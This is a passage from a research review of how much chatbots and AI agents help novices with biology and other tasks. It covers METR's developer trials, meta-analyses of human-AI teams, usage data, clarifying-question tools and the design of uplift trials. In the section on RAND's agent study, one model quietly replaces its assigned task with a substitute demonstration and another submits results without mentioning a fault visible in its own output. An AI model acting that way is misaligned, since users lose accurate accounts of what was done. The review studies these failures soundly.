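Software developers are the heaviest professional users of these tools, and METR has tested some of them twice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

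These programmers were experts who knew their own projects very well, so a lack of domain knowledge can't explain the slowdown. If anything, their expertise left the AI less to add. Novices are in the opposite position, so a slowdown among expert programmers is poor evidence that novices in biology would gain nothing.

METR then started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions at each one. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers' tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new developers' tasks took 4% less time (interval: 15% less to 9% more).

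Practice may explain part of the developers' change from 19% slower to 18% faster in under a year, but the models also improved, and the trial didn't test the effect of one without the other. Comparing returning developers with new ones doesn't isolate the effect of practice either, because the new recruits could also have gained experience with AI during 2025, and they worked on smaller and less mature projects. The 14-point difference between the two groups is about as large as one would expect from chance alone.

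The developers' growing attachment to AI also damaged the experiment. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more willing to refuse. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI would have helped most, so METR regards its estimates as probable lower bounds and its data as very weak evidence of how large the increase was. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) is more confident, describing the newer models as causing "material acceleration". The longer account's caution seems better justified, because both intervals include zero.

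For biology, this episode shows that a trial's result can go out of date within a year, even when some of the participants are the same. It doesn't show how much of the change was due to the participants. Biology researchers may also face METR's recruitment problem if they repeat their trials with people who now routinely consult chatbots.

### Why combining judgements may stay difficult

Two large reviews by the same three researchers provide the strongest evidence that some of the difficulty will remain after people get used to chatbots. That would suggest unfamiliarity was not the only cause of the poor results.

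Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Most of the systems were older kinds of AI, not chatbots. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses occurred where the AI was stronger than the people, while adding AI produced gains where the people were stronger.

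In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, reviewed only studies of generative AI and used AI agents to find and read them. The review covers 420 papers, almost none of which appeared in the earlier one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

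Two nearly separate sets of studies, using very different technology, both found that people working with AI did worse than the AI alone, which is hard to attribute to a few clumsy users. Participants could have matched the AI by submitting its answer, so those who fell short either failed to get that answer from it or replaced it with something worse. This happened in experiments on many subjects. Relying on the AI too little or too much can cause the shortfall.

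The figure probably exaggerates the shortfall a little, because researchers pick the better performer, person or AI, after seeing the results, as with the best model in Zhang and colleagues' study. If a person and an AI were equally able and a study had 30 scores for each, this would create an apparent shortfall of about 0.1 standard deviations even if there were no real one. The effect is smaller when one is clearly better than the other. Removing eight outlying experiments also reduces the estimated shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20.

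These reviews can't establish that the limit is permanent, because they combine separate experiments and don't follow the same people as they gain experience. The 2026 review discusses no associations with how practised the users were. Participants in a typical experiment probably had an hour or so with an unfamiliar setup. The evidence that practised users also combine their judgement badly with a machine's comes from elsewhere, mainly from the Pakistani doctors, who had 20 hours of instruction and still scored 11.5 points lower than the model.

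The 2026 review suggests one possible way to reduce the losses. People and AI did better when they divided the work than when they worked on the same thing, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their analysis of such features is exploratory, since studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. RAND's teams mostly ended up dividing tasks with the chatbot and their scores didn't rise, but their models refused or erred too often for this to be a fair test.

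The AI is almost always stronger than a biology novice. The reviews suggest that in this situation novices will gain a good deal from a chatbot but still fall short of what it can do alone, which is what Zhang and colleagues found in their computer-based tests. The reviews are much less useful for predicting the results of laboratory work, because a chatbot can't do that work alone and so there is no model-alone score for the whole task. If the model chose the materials and the novice did the pipetting, the model would be making the choices that it often got wrong in the Active Site trial.

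## Surveys and usage records: whether users are getting better

Researchers need more than single experiments to find out whether people get better at working with AI over months or years. AI companies hold millions of conversations and know when each user signed up. Surveys show how many people have ever used a chatbot, which suggests how a trial's volunteers today might differ from those of 2023 to 2025.

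### Who has used a chatbot

A random sample of US adults would include far more chatbot users now than in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 34% of US adults said they had used ChatGPT by June 2025, about double the 2023 share, and 44% said so by February 2026.

| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
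| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Pew reworded the question in 2026 to ask about other chatbots too, which may account for part of the latest rise. In the 2026 survey, 49% of the 5,119 adults used a chatbot of any kind, according to The Next Web (2026), compared with about a third in 2024.

But uplift trials don't recruit at random. Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, and the share of adults under 30 who used ChatGPT rose by only three points between 2025 and 2026. Students in these trials were already using chatbots more than others their age. About half of those in OpenAI's trial used LLMs daily, at roughly the time Pew found that a third of under-30s had ever tried ChatGPT. A repeat of the Active Site trial would therefore probably recruit students who had used chatbots for longer, but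 not many more who had used them at all. The change would be larger in a trial of established scientists like OpenAI's biologists, very few of whom used LLMs daily.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenAI's own usage data. According to a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, ChatGPT grew from 100 million users in early 2024 to over 700 million in 2025, who sent 2.6 billion messages a day, or under four each. At that rate, an average user would need about seven months to send the 800 prompts that the average participant in Active Site's LLM arm sent in eight weeks. Those participants ended up less convinced that the models helped them, so the volume of another half-year of casual use seems unlikely to change much by itself. Some people use ChatGPT far more than average, though, and trial volunteers may be among them.

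Ordinary chatbot use also differs from laboratory work in subject matter. Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Some requests for practical guidance may resemble troubleshooting an experiment, but drafting a letter does not.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of users became more active over time as models improved and people found new uses. Slashdot's summary adds that long-term users' daily activity had been flat since June 2025, and that nearly all the recent growth came from new sign-ups. Both findings concern how much people use ChatGPT. Someone who sends twice as many messages may have become better at using it, or may be using it for more tasks with no more skill than before.

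### Experienced users and successful conversations

Anthropic (2026) tried to measure skill more directly in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It sampled conversations on Claude's website from one week in February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared the two groups on the same narrow kinds of request, and was about 4 points after it also allowed for the model, country and purpose of the conversation.

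In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, interprets this as proof that "you can develop skills that make you better at getting value out of Claude". Anthropic's report is more careful. It calls the result consistent with learning by doing, but also with differences between early and late adopters and with survivorship bias, in which people who got little from Claude have stopped using it and so don't appear in the data.

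A gap of this size could arise just because less successful users leave sooner. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 80%, for an average of 70%, and nobody improves. If 30% of the less successful half and 70% of the more successful half remain after six months, and everyone holds the same number of conversations, the average among these users is 74%, four points higher than among new users. Anthropic's adjustments don't remove this problem, because they only match people doing similar tasks, and the people who left are still missing from the data.

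Early adopters also wrote more complex prompts, which required almost one more year of schooling to understand for each additional year since sign-up. People who had joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, against 44% for the newest users. Better models, at least, can't explain the gap in success, since both groups were using Claude in the same week. But model improvements would seriously complicate any comparison of conversations from 2024 with conversations from 2026.

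The measure of success is also weak for this purpose, because Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded and could see only the conversation. If a beginner received a wrong DNA sequence, thanked Claude and left to order it, the conversation would probably count as a success. If someone questioned Claude about a doubtful detail and ended up unsure, the conversation might count as a failure, although that person had used the chatbot better.

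Even if learning explained the whole difference, the effect would be modest. In the computer-based tests, beginners in biology trailed the best model by 18 and 24 points on two sets of questions. Everyday requests leave less room for improvement than those questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to expect six months of ordinary use to close most of the gap.

### Following the same people

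Researchers have to follow individual users to separate the effect of learning from the effect of people leaving. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of those remaining would be new users.

Individual Copilot users changed little over the six months. Their messages became 6–10% more complex (judged by sentence length) and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%. Users as a whole changed about three times as much in the same direction, because later arrivals had different habits from the people who joined before them. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in individuals. People who were active on more days wrote more complex messages, sent more messages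 per conversation and completed more of their tasks. This suggested learning, but heavy users had differed from light users since their earliest conversations.

This is the best evidence here that experienced and inexperienced users can differ without much learning. It makes it harder to attribute Anthropic's 4 points to skill, but doesn't rule that out. People used Copilot in early 2024 largely as a search engine, with simple factual lookups making up 62% of tasks at the start of the study, and people who only look things up have little to learn. Heavy users were those active on 26 days or more, which may be too little practice for a difficult skill. Individual users may also have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the averages.

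The completion figures need particular caution. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether each task was complete. On a test sample, it agreed with two human readers 52% and 39% of the time, and the readers agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the model's agreement with the readers across all conversations would be 72% and 81%, because the sample overrepresented rare labels. They also found that many conversations marked as incomplete had no clear task, as when someone typed only "Hi", so they treat completion as a sign of how concrete the request was. Completion is still somewhat relevant to uplift trials, since vague requests were one reason participants failed to get an answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer was right.

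Surveys that follow people over time also lose participants. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed about 2,000 Claude users. *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) gives the numbers as 2,192 people in March and 624 of them (28%) again in September. Their average rating of their own capabilities fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and Anthropic found no evidence that changes in their use of Claude explained the fall. The question covered capabilities in general, not skill with a chatbot. A survey of chatbot skill that lost 72% of its respondents would have to explain what happened to them.

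### The four habits in the records

Poor prompting is the habit with the most evidence, and it appears fairly steady. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from users who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. They separated what people asked for from how they worded the request. New kinds of task kept appearing at a constant rate, but most people settled on two to four ways of wording their requests within about five conversations. People who used a word in those early conversations were about 6 to 49 times as likely to use it later as people who hadn't.

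Users who keep the same wording may have settled quickly on something that works. But users didn't converge on a shared expert style either. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because chatbots give some plausible reply to almost anything, so a weak prompt often gets an acceptable answer and the user has no sign that a better one was available. They conclude that designers shouldn't assume users are actively learning. Their result is another reason not to measure skill by how long or how often someone has used a chatbot.

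The exception was a group of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording became more varied again after the switch, as it had been when they were beginners. New models may prompt people to experiment. People may also have used GPT-4 for different tasks, since Zhu and colleagues found that users word different kinds of task differently. WildChat's users aren't typical of chatbot users, though. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resembled the heaviest users of Copilot.

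The evidence on follow-up questions is mixed. Copilot users didn't ask more of them as they gained experience, and those with a moderate number of active days sent fewer messages per conversation over time. But according to the March edition of the Economic Index, longer-term Claude users were more likely to refine their work with Claude over several exchanges and much less likely to hand over a task entirely. In 2025, Anthropic had suggested that experienced users might instead automate more of their work.

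Message counts are becoming harder to interpret because they depend so much on the product. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that people who wrote a blog post in Claude's chat or Cowork products typically went through 13 rounds of conversation. People with similar requests in Claude Code, where the model works through a task by itself, typically wrote one prompt. A researcher who counted follow-up questions across all of Anthropic's products would find a decline but learn very little about users' skill.

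None of these studies measures whether people reject correct answers. That would require knowing which answers were correct, which is rarely possible for millions of private conversations. Surveys don't measure it either. The Next Web reports that 40% of adults in Pew's 2026 survey thought AI would make society worse, but a person can believe that and still accept whatever a chatbot tells them about a failed experiment.

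Nobody has measured the habit of abandoning workable approaches either. When a conversation stops, the user may have solved the problem, given up or continued with another company's chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users tried 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject towards the end of their recorded use than at the beginning. These users may have learned what Copilot was good for, or they may have stopped asking for some things after one poor reply, in which case experience would be making the habit worse.

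### Accepting answers without checking them

Familiarity may also make people less careful. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from a week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours it regards as signs of using AI well. In 85.7% of the conversations, people built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so the share among all conversations must be lower. People who did this were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not.

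When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a piece of code, people were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Some may have checked the work outside the chat, for instance by running the code. A laboratory protocol is also a finished product, but a beginner can test it only by carrying it out. Anthropic plans to compare new and experienced users on these behaviours but has not published the comparison, so the figures can't show whether checking declines with practice.

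Even users with extensive practice have to choose what to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied a workforce that uses AI about as heavily as any. Even the non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced, and many now build tools to monitor the agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools, but it was measured by quantities such as the amount of code or the number of contracts, which can rise even if employees check less.

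Whether accepting more of a model's answers raises people's scores depends on how well they would do alone. The best model on the molecular biology test was right 49% of the time. A beginner who would be right 10% of the time alone would score about 30% if they accepted a random half of that model's answers, and 45% if they accepted 90% of them. This looks like a large gain in skill, but the beginner has only become more trusting, and the share of questions on which they accept a wrong answer rises from about 26% to 46%. For someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, the same change lowers the score from 55% to 50%.

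In an uplift trial based on written questions, beginners' greater readiness to accept a chatbot's answers would count as uplift. In a laboratory, the extra wrong answers they accepted would lead to failed experiments, which would at least give them a reason to doubt the next answer. Most people who use chatbots for everyday writing and questions rarely get such a clear sign that an answer was wrong.

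## Tests of newer tools: whether they ask less skill of the user

People's habits with chatbots seem to change slowly, but the tools have changed a lot since the early trials. Participants in RAND's and OpenAI's trials exchanged text with a chatbot. They had to supply the context, phrase the request, decide when to press further and carry out its suggestions. Developers have since moved some of that work into the software. If users did that work badly in the early trials, newer tools could improve the results even if users are no more skilled.

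In the invented example from the first section, a tool that turned every question into a well-phrased one would raise the moderately skilled user's success rate from 40% to 60%. That user would still be 22 points behind a perfect user, because the tool wouldn't make them better at acting on right answers.

### Wording and missing details

In OpenAI's biology trial, a training session taught participants to ask GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models now produce such steps before they answer, so users no longer need to know to ask for them. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared prompting methods on school-level maths problems across GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and argues that elaborate prompts lose their value as models improve. In a narrower check, *ReasonIF* (2025) found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning had little effect on three open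 reasoning models. That check measured whether the models followed instructions about how to reason, not whether their answers were right.

In *DETAIL Matters* (2025), more specific prompts improved the accuracy of GPT-4 and o3-mini on 30 reasoning tasks, especially for smaller models and for procedural tasks. Both models are now old, but specific prompts probably still help, because a reasoning model can make up for a clumsy sentence but can't work out which step a user skipped if the user never mentions it.

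Wording can still change the answer when a question calls for judgement. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical gene data with two prompts that had nearly the same meaning, and the models picked noticeably different sets of genes. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been responding to a real difference in the request. However, each prompt gave very stable results when the researchers repeated it. A novice who checks an answer by asking the same question twice could therefore get the same reply and take it as confirmation, even though a small change of wording would have changed it.

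### Tools that ask for what is missing

A chatbot that asks questions could make up for users who leave out details and don't follow up. Doctors already ask such questions when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and history alone matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper argues that researchers should test whether models ask the key questions first, since patients often don't know which facts matter.

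*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version that Google researchers had tuned to seek context. Each of 130 adults discussed their own health questions with both versions, in random order. The tuned version asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, and the ordinary one in 8.0%. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with the tuned version and 3.29 with the ordinary one. Participants found the tuned version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference about which to use in future.

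This is fairly good evidence that the software can prompt a longer exchange without any user training. About 15% of the participants had never used a chatbot before, but Sayres and colleagues don't report their results separately. The study measured satisfaction, not whether participants reached correct conclusions. The tuned version also had a different screen layout, with the questions in one column and the answer so far in another, so the effect of the layout can't be separated from that of the tuning.

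The layout probably mattered, because an earlier version without it had failed. In one round of interviews, the chatbot put its questions at varying places in long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. In another round, the chatbot held back its answer for several turns and asked only questions, and all ten participants replied to them. A researcher who read only the first set of transcripts would have thought those users were unwilling to follow up.

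Asking the user questions can also make a model perform worse. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did much worse when they received the facts over several turns instead of all at once, and other research in which simply telling models to ask clarifying questions lowered their performance. A user who has learned to type "ask me questions first" may therefore gain less than someone whose tool was built to ask them.

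A larger Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), invited 5,960 US adults and compared two versions of an agent built to lead people through preparing for a doctor's appointment against a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better matched to each patient's circumstances, and about as safe. Users of the agents more often said that they felt prepared and knew what to ask. As in the 2025 study, these ratings were made soon after a conversation, and nobody checked whether the appointments went better.

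*From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a similar feature in an agent for automated laboratories. When a scientist's request is ambiguous, the agent can ask up to ten questions, each with suggested answers. These should help people who would struggle to phrase a reply, but a beginner may have to guess which answer is true of their experiment, while a scientist can tell. A novice who doesn't know what healthy cells look like can't reliably say whether theirs are healthy, whereas most patients can say whether they have had a recent infection.

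A tool that asks users questions also has to avoid being misled by their mistaken accounts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that when family or friends played down a patient's symptoms, the advice from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, shifted in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, interval 3.7 to 36.6).

### Searching, citing and looking at pictures

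Research tools take over a different part of the work, finding and comparing sources. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, notes that a plain chat model draws only on text from before its training cutoff and can't trace an answer to its source. A tool that searches the web and writes a report removes both limits, and it searches further than a user who would stop after one reply. Zhang and colleagues let beginners choose when to use Google's Deep Research, so the study can't show how much it helped.

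Citations also give novices something they can check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Comparing a claim with the paper it cites takes less knowledge of biology than judging the claim unaided, but the user has to open the paper. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a workshop for people who maintain biology databases. In one exercise, an agent searches for papers about a yeast gene, and the organisers deliberately exposed participants to abstracts it had made up, to teach them to verify its output.

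There is much less evidence about images, video and speech. The Los Alamos volunteers found live video and voice distracting, and 40% of the LLM arm in Hong and colleagues' trial had no recorded image upload. A field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba suggests that uploads might also be low when users get better help. The paper, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found that customer service staff with an AI assistant became more proactive, and that their customers then wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. The parallel is loose, because those customers were dealing with people.

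### Agents that do the work

Agents could make the biggest difference to users who give up too early. An agent can run a program, read the error message and try again without waiting for the user. In the earlier example of a plan with five choices, each right 80% of the time, an agent that found and repaired half of its mistakes would raise the chance that the whole plan works from about 33% to 59%. This applies only to work the agent can test on a computer. To find out whether cells are alive, it needs a person or a connected instrument to check them.

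Software gives the clearest comparison of agents with older tools. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, had 20 students work on realistic programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly offered chat and code suggestions, and with the agent OpenHands. All the students used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used an agent. They solved 60% of the problems with the agent and 25% with Copilot. On the problems they solved, they spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot, but the total with the agent was about 28 minutes when its working time was included.

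The students did better with the agent, which they had never used, than with Copilot, which they used every week. Most of them pasted the same task description into both. Some said that Copilot then needed more specifics, whereas the agent could find the context itself in the project's files. Here the newer tool replaced some prompting skill. The comparison isn't perfect, because the agent always ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 while students could choose among several models in Copilot's chat, though the researchers considered those models similarly capable.

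Chen and colleagues had also picked problems that existing agents hadn't solved by themselves, so the students' 60% suggests that people contributed something, perhaps by telling the agent that its first attempt didn't work. But agents' results vary between runs, and some might have solved the problems on a second try. To test this properly, the researchers would have had to run the same agent alone on the same problems during the study.

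Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, held the model fixed. They randomly assigned 54 computing students to build a small web game with GPT-4.1, either as an agent that edited their code or as a chatbot. The chatbot could give only short, generic snippets and couldn't see the students' work, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of agents over ordinary chatbots. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately. Students who had done better on an earlier quiz about web programming produced better games with the chatbot, but quiz scores made no detectable difference with the agent, because nearly everyone who used it did well.

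That quiz measured domain knowledge. With the agent, students who knew more beforehand no longer had an advantage in getting a working product, but in both groups they still understood the product better. Students with the agent scored much lower than the others on questions about their own code. Copied task requirements made up 79% of the prompts to the agent. Students who prompted this way could check whether the game worked by playing it, but biology novices rarely have such a quick test.

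### RAND's study of agents and biological software

The programs that researchers use for biological design normally require expertise to choose and run. The concern is that someone with a general life-science background could ask an AI agent to do both. RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such programs, using seven models released between February and April 2026.

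The agents were good at choosing a program when the question described what the program should do, and many models scored around 80% or more. When the question described a biological goal instead, most scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the fall, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so their difficulty may have differed for other reasons. Still, people usually start with a goal, and domain knowledge helps them turn it into a precise request.

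Lee and colleagues then had the agents carry out basic operations with two of the programs, ten times for each combination of model and prompt. Many agents succeeded often, but few succeeded every time. The researchers imitated users with more expertise by including more biological information in the prompts. The fuller prompts helped with the simplest target, made no consistent difference to some tasks and coincided with worse results on another. Lee and colleagues conclude that even people who know a lot of biology may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs.

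The failures show what the user still has to do. Many came from a single mistake in an otherwise sensible approach. One model often abandoned the task when the computer had no graphics processor, despite instructions that the machine was adequate, and produced a substitute demonstration instead. Users had the same habit of abandoning workable approaches. Another model sometimes submitted a result without mentioning a fault that was visible in its own output.

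Lee and colleagues think that a user who was new to the software but diligent about checking and asking questions might have prevented many of these failures. That is plausible for the abandoned task, where the user would only have had to object, but less so for a fault in the data, which a novice would first have to recognise. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how often novices would notice either problem. The work was also all done on computers, and nobody tested whether the designs would function. Lee and colleagues conclude only that agents could lower the expertise needed to use such software, not that they let novices succeed.

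An agent's performance also depends on how developers set it up. *AI for Biologists* reports that tools a system called Paper2Agent built around one genetics model outperformed general agents. Measurements of what novices can do with an agent may therefore become outdated even faster than those made with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues' agent used a model from early 2025, and Balepur and colleagues' study, published in 2026, also used a 2025 model. RAND's agents ran on later models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

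### Easier to use, easier to believe

None of these changes makes a distrustful user act on a right answer. An agent that acts without waiting for the user avoids this problem, but the user also loses the chance to reject a wrong answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this makes agents different from search engines, which people gradually learned to judge. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent proposes actions for the user to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan.

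Balepur and colleagues saw some of this in how students reviewed the agent's edits. Six students sometimes sent a new prompt without reviewing the last change, which accepted it automatically. They averaged 62% on the questions about their code, while seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. The groups were very small and the more careful students had known more at the start, so the difference may not be due to the reviewing. Even the careful students scored below the average of the students with the chatbot. In Chen and colleagues' study, 55% of students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, a result that fell just short of statistical significance.

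Reasoning models may increase over-reliance because they give long explanations. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites earlier studies that found stronger over-reliance on harder tasks and with more elaborate explanations. Biology novices in uplift trials face hard tasks by design. If a long explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing, they have little knowledge to help them spot the error.

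Polished tools still often give wrong answers in some settings. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT Health, a product designed for the public, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Users no longer needed to write a good prompt, but they would have needed some medical knowledge to see that the advice was wrong.

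*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists ways to make people stop and think, such as an extra click or a disclaimer at an important decision. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes experiments in which interfaces that forced people to think analytically reduced over-reliance. Such measures may not raise a novice's score, though, because beginners seldom have a better answer of their own. A pause helps only if it leads to a check the beginner can carry out, such as opening a cited source or asking a second model.

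Users may not want the pause. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Balepur and colleagues' students preferred the agent even though they knew they understood their code less well with it. One said, "I didn't have to think at all."

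## How trials could separate user skill from model capability

If researchers repeated the early trials with today's tools, any improvement could come from better tools or from more practised users. Separating these causes requires a different trial design. That design depends on which users the participants are meant to represent, and researchers disagree about that.

### Typical users or the most capable ones

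OpenAI let people in its LLM arm ignore GPT-4 and accepted that this might understate what the model could do. It called the choice "arguably in line with real misuses", because hostile people may also wrongly dismiss chatbots. The best argument for this design is that a trial should estimate what happens when ordinary people get a model. Most of them will never take a course in prompting, and some will give up after one bad reply. If researchers train participants to use the model well, they measure uplift for a kind of user who is rare outside the trial.

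The other view is that a trial should estimate what the most capable user could do. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", partly because novices will probably learn to get more help from models. An attacker has more time than a volunteer. Someone who prompts badly at first can practise on harmless problems and try again a year later, and a single success would be enough to cause a disaster.

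A trial's average result can easily hide a small group of novices who use chatbots very well. Suppose 7% of novices succeed without a chatbot, and access raises that chance to 40% for one novice in ten but doesn't help the others. The LLM arm's success rate then rises only to about 10%. In an arm of 77 people, that is eight successes instead of five, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

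Which view is right depends partly on whether a developer can reverse a model's release. Righetti, writing for METR, limits his proposal for twice-yearly trials to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. For those models, a trial of typical users may be enough if researchers repeat it as users improve. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and go on learning to use it, so the estimate has to allow for skills that people will acquire later.

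OpenAI's own trial fell between testing typical users and testing the most capable ones. OpenAI trained participants because one of the trial's design principles was to draw out the model's full ability, but it let them choose whether to use the model. The result therefore describes people who had been taught to use a chatbot but might not have used it.

Another objection is that average novices are the wrong people to study. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with some expertise can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, so they should benefit from a model before beginners do, and a trial of beginners would then detect the danger late. But there are far more beginners than experts,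 and they are easier to compare with one another, since two experts may have very different training.

Experts are also expensive. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour. At that rate, paying one expert to attend all 156 hours of the Active Site trial would cost $15,600, and paying 150 would cost about $2.3 million, more than the whole trial cost with novices.

### What participants learned beforehand

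Researchers have prepared participants in very different ways.

| Trial | Preparation in using chatbots | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | A two-page guide | Every team |
| OpenAI | A training session, with time to try the model and question staff | Both arms |
| Anthropic (planning trial, 2025) | No specific guidance | – |
| Hong and colleagues | Four hours of lessons and exercises | Both arms, before randomisation |
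| Zhang and colleagues | Earlier experience of writing prompts or evaluating models | Some recruits |

None of these trials tested whether the preparation worked. Either everyone in a trial had the same lessons, or the researchers didn't report separate results for experienced participants. Comparing trials can't show whether it worked, because the models, tasks and time limits also differed.

In interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers who had run uplift trials warned that lessons given only to the LLM arm might teach some biology, which would make the chatbot look more useful than it was. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching both arms with general examples. But general lessons leave beginners to work out for themselves how a feature applies to a failed experiment. The researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said participants might not know they could upload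 images, which many people in the Active Site trial apparently never tried.

Most of those researchers thought that participants should be trained or already familiar with chatbots if a trial is meant to measure the most a model can do. Many said that participants in LLM arms use the tools less than expected, but some had seen participants use them more than expected and forget that they could still search the internet. Useful training would therefore need to cover when to use other sources as well as how to question the chatbot.

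Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training in future trials. More training would bring participants closer to the skill of the most capable users. But a trial would show whether a lack of training held back the 2025 participants only if some people went without the extra training.

### Randomising the lessons as well as the chatbot

The most direct test is a two-by-two trial, which randomises access and training separately. Half the participants get a chatbot and half have only the internet. Within each half, some take a course in using chatbots and the others take an equally long course on something unrelated, so that everyone gets the same attention from staff.

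Suppose untrained people score 20 with the internet and 30 with a chatbot, while trained people score 22 and 42. The uplift is 10 points without training and 20 with it, so training added 10 points of uplift. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction. The trial needs a trained internet group because training can also help people who don't have a chatbot, as it does here by 2 points.

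An interaction takes many more participants to detect than an ordinary difference. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of individual scores (how widely they spread) and $N$ the number of participants. In a two-arm trial, each average comes from $N/2$ people and has a variance of $2\sigma^2/N$. Variances add when one average is subtracted from another, so the standard error of the uplift, its typical error from chance, is

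$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{N}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

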